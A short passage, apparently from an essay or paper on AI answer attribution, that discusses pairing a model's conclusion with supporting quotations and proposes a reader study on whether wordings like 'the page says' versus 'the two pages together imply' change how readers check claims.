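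For such questions, an answer can give both a conclusion and the quotations that support it. "No" followed by the two quotations about the directors would have done this in a few lines. Worledge and colleagues suggest a similar mixture, quoting the points that most need checking and wording the rest more freely. This would give each side much of what it wants, but the reader must still recognise that "No" is the model's own conclusion.

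Researchers could test whether readers distinguish a reported claim from an inferred one by showing them the same claim introduced by "the page says" or by "the two pages together imply", and asking whether they expect to find it stated on either page. If some of the claims were false, the researchers could also test whether the second wording leads people to check more often, and whether it makes them reject sound inferences along with bad ones.
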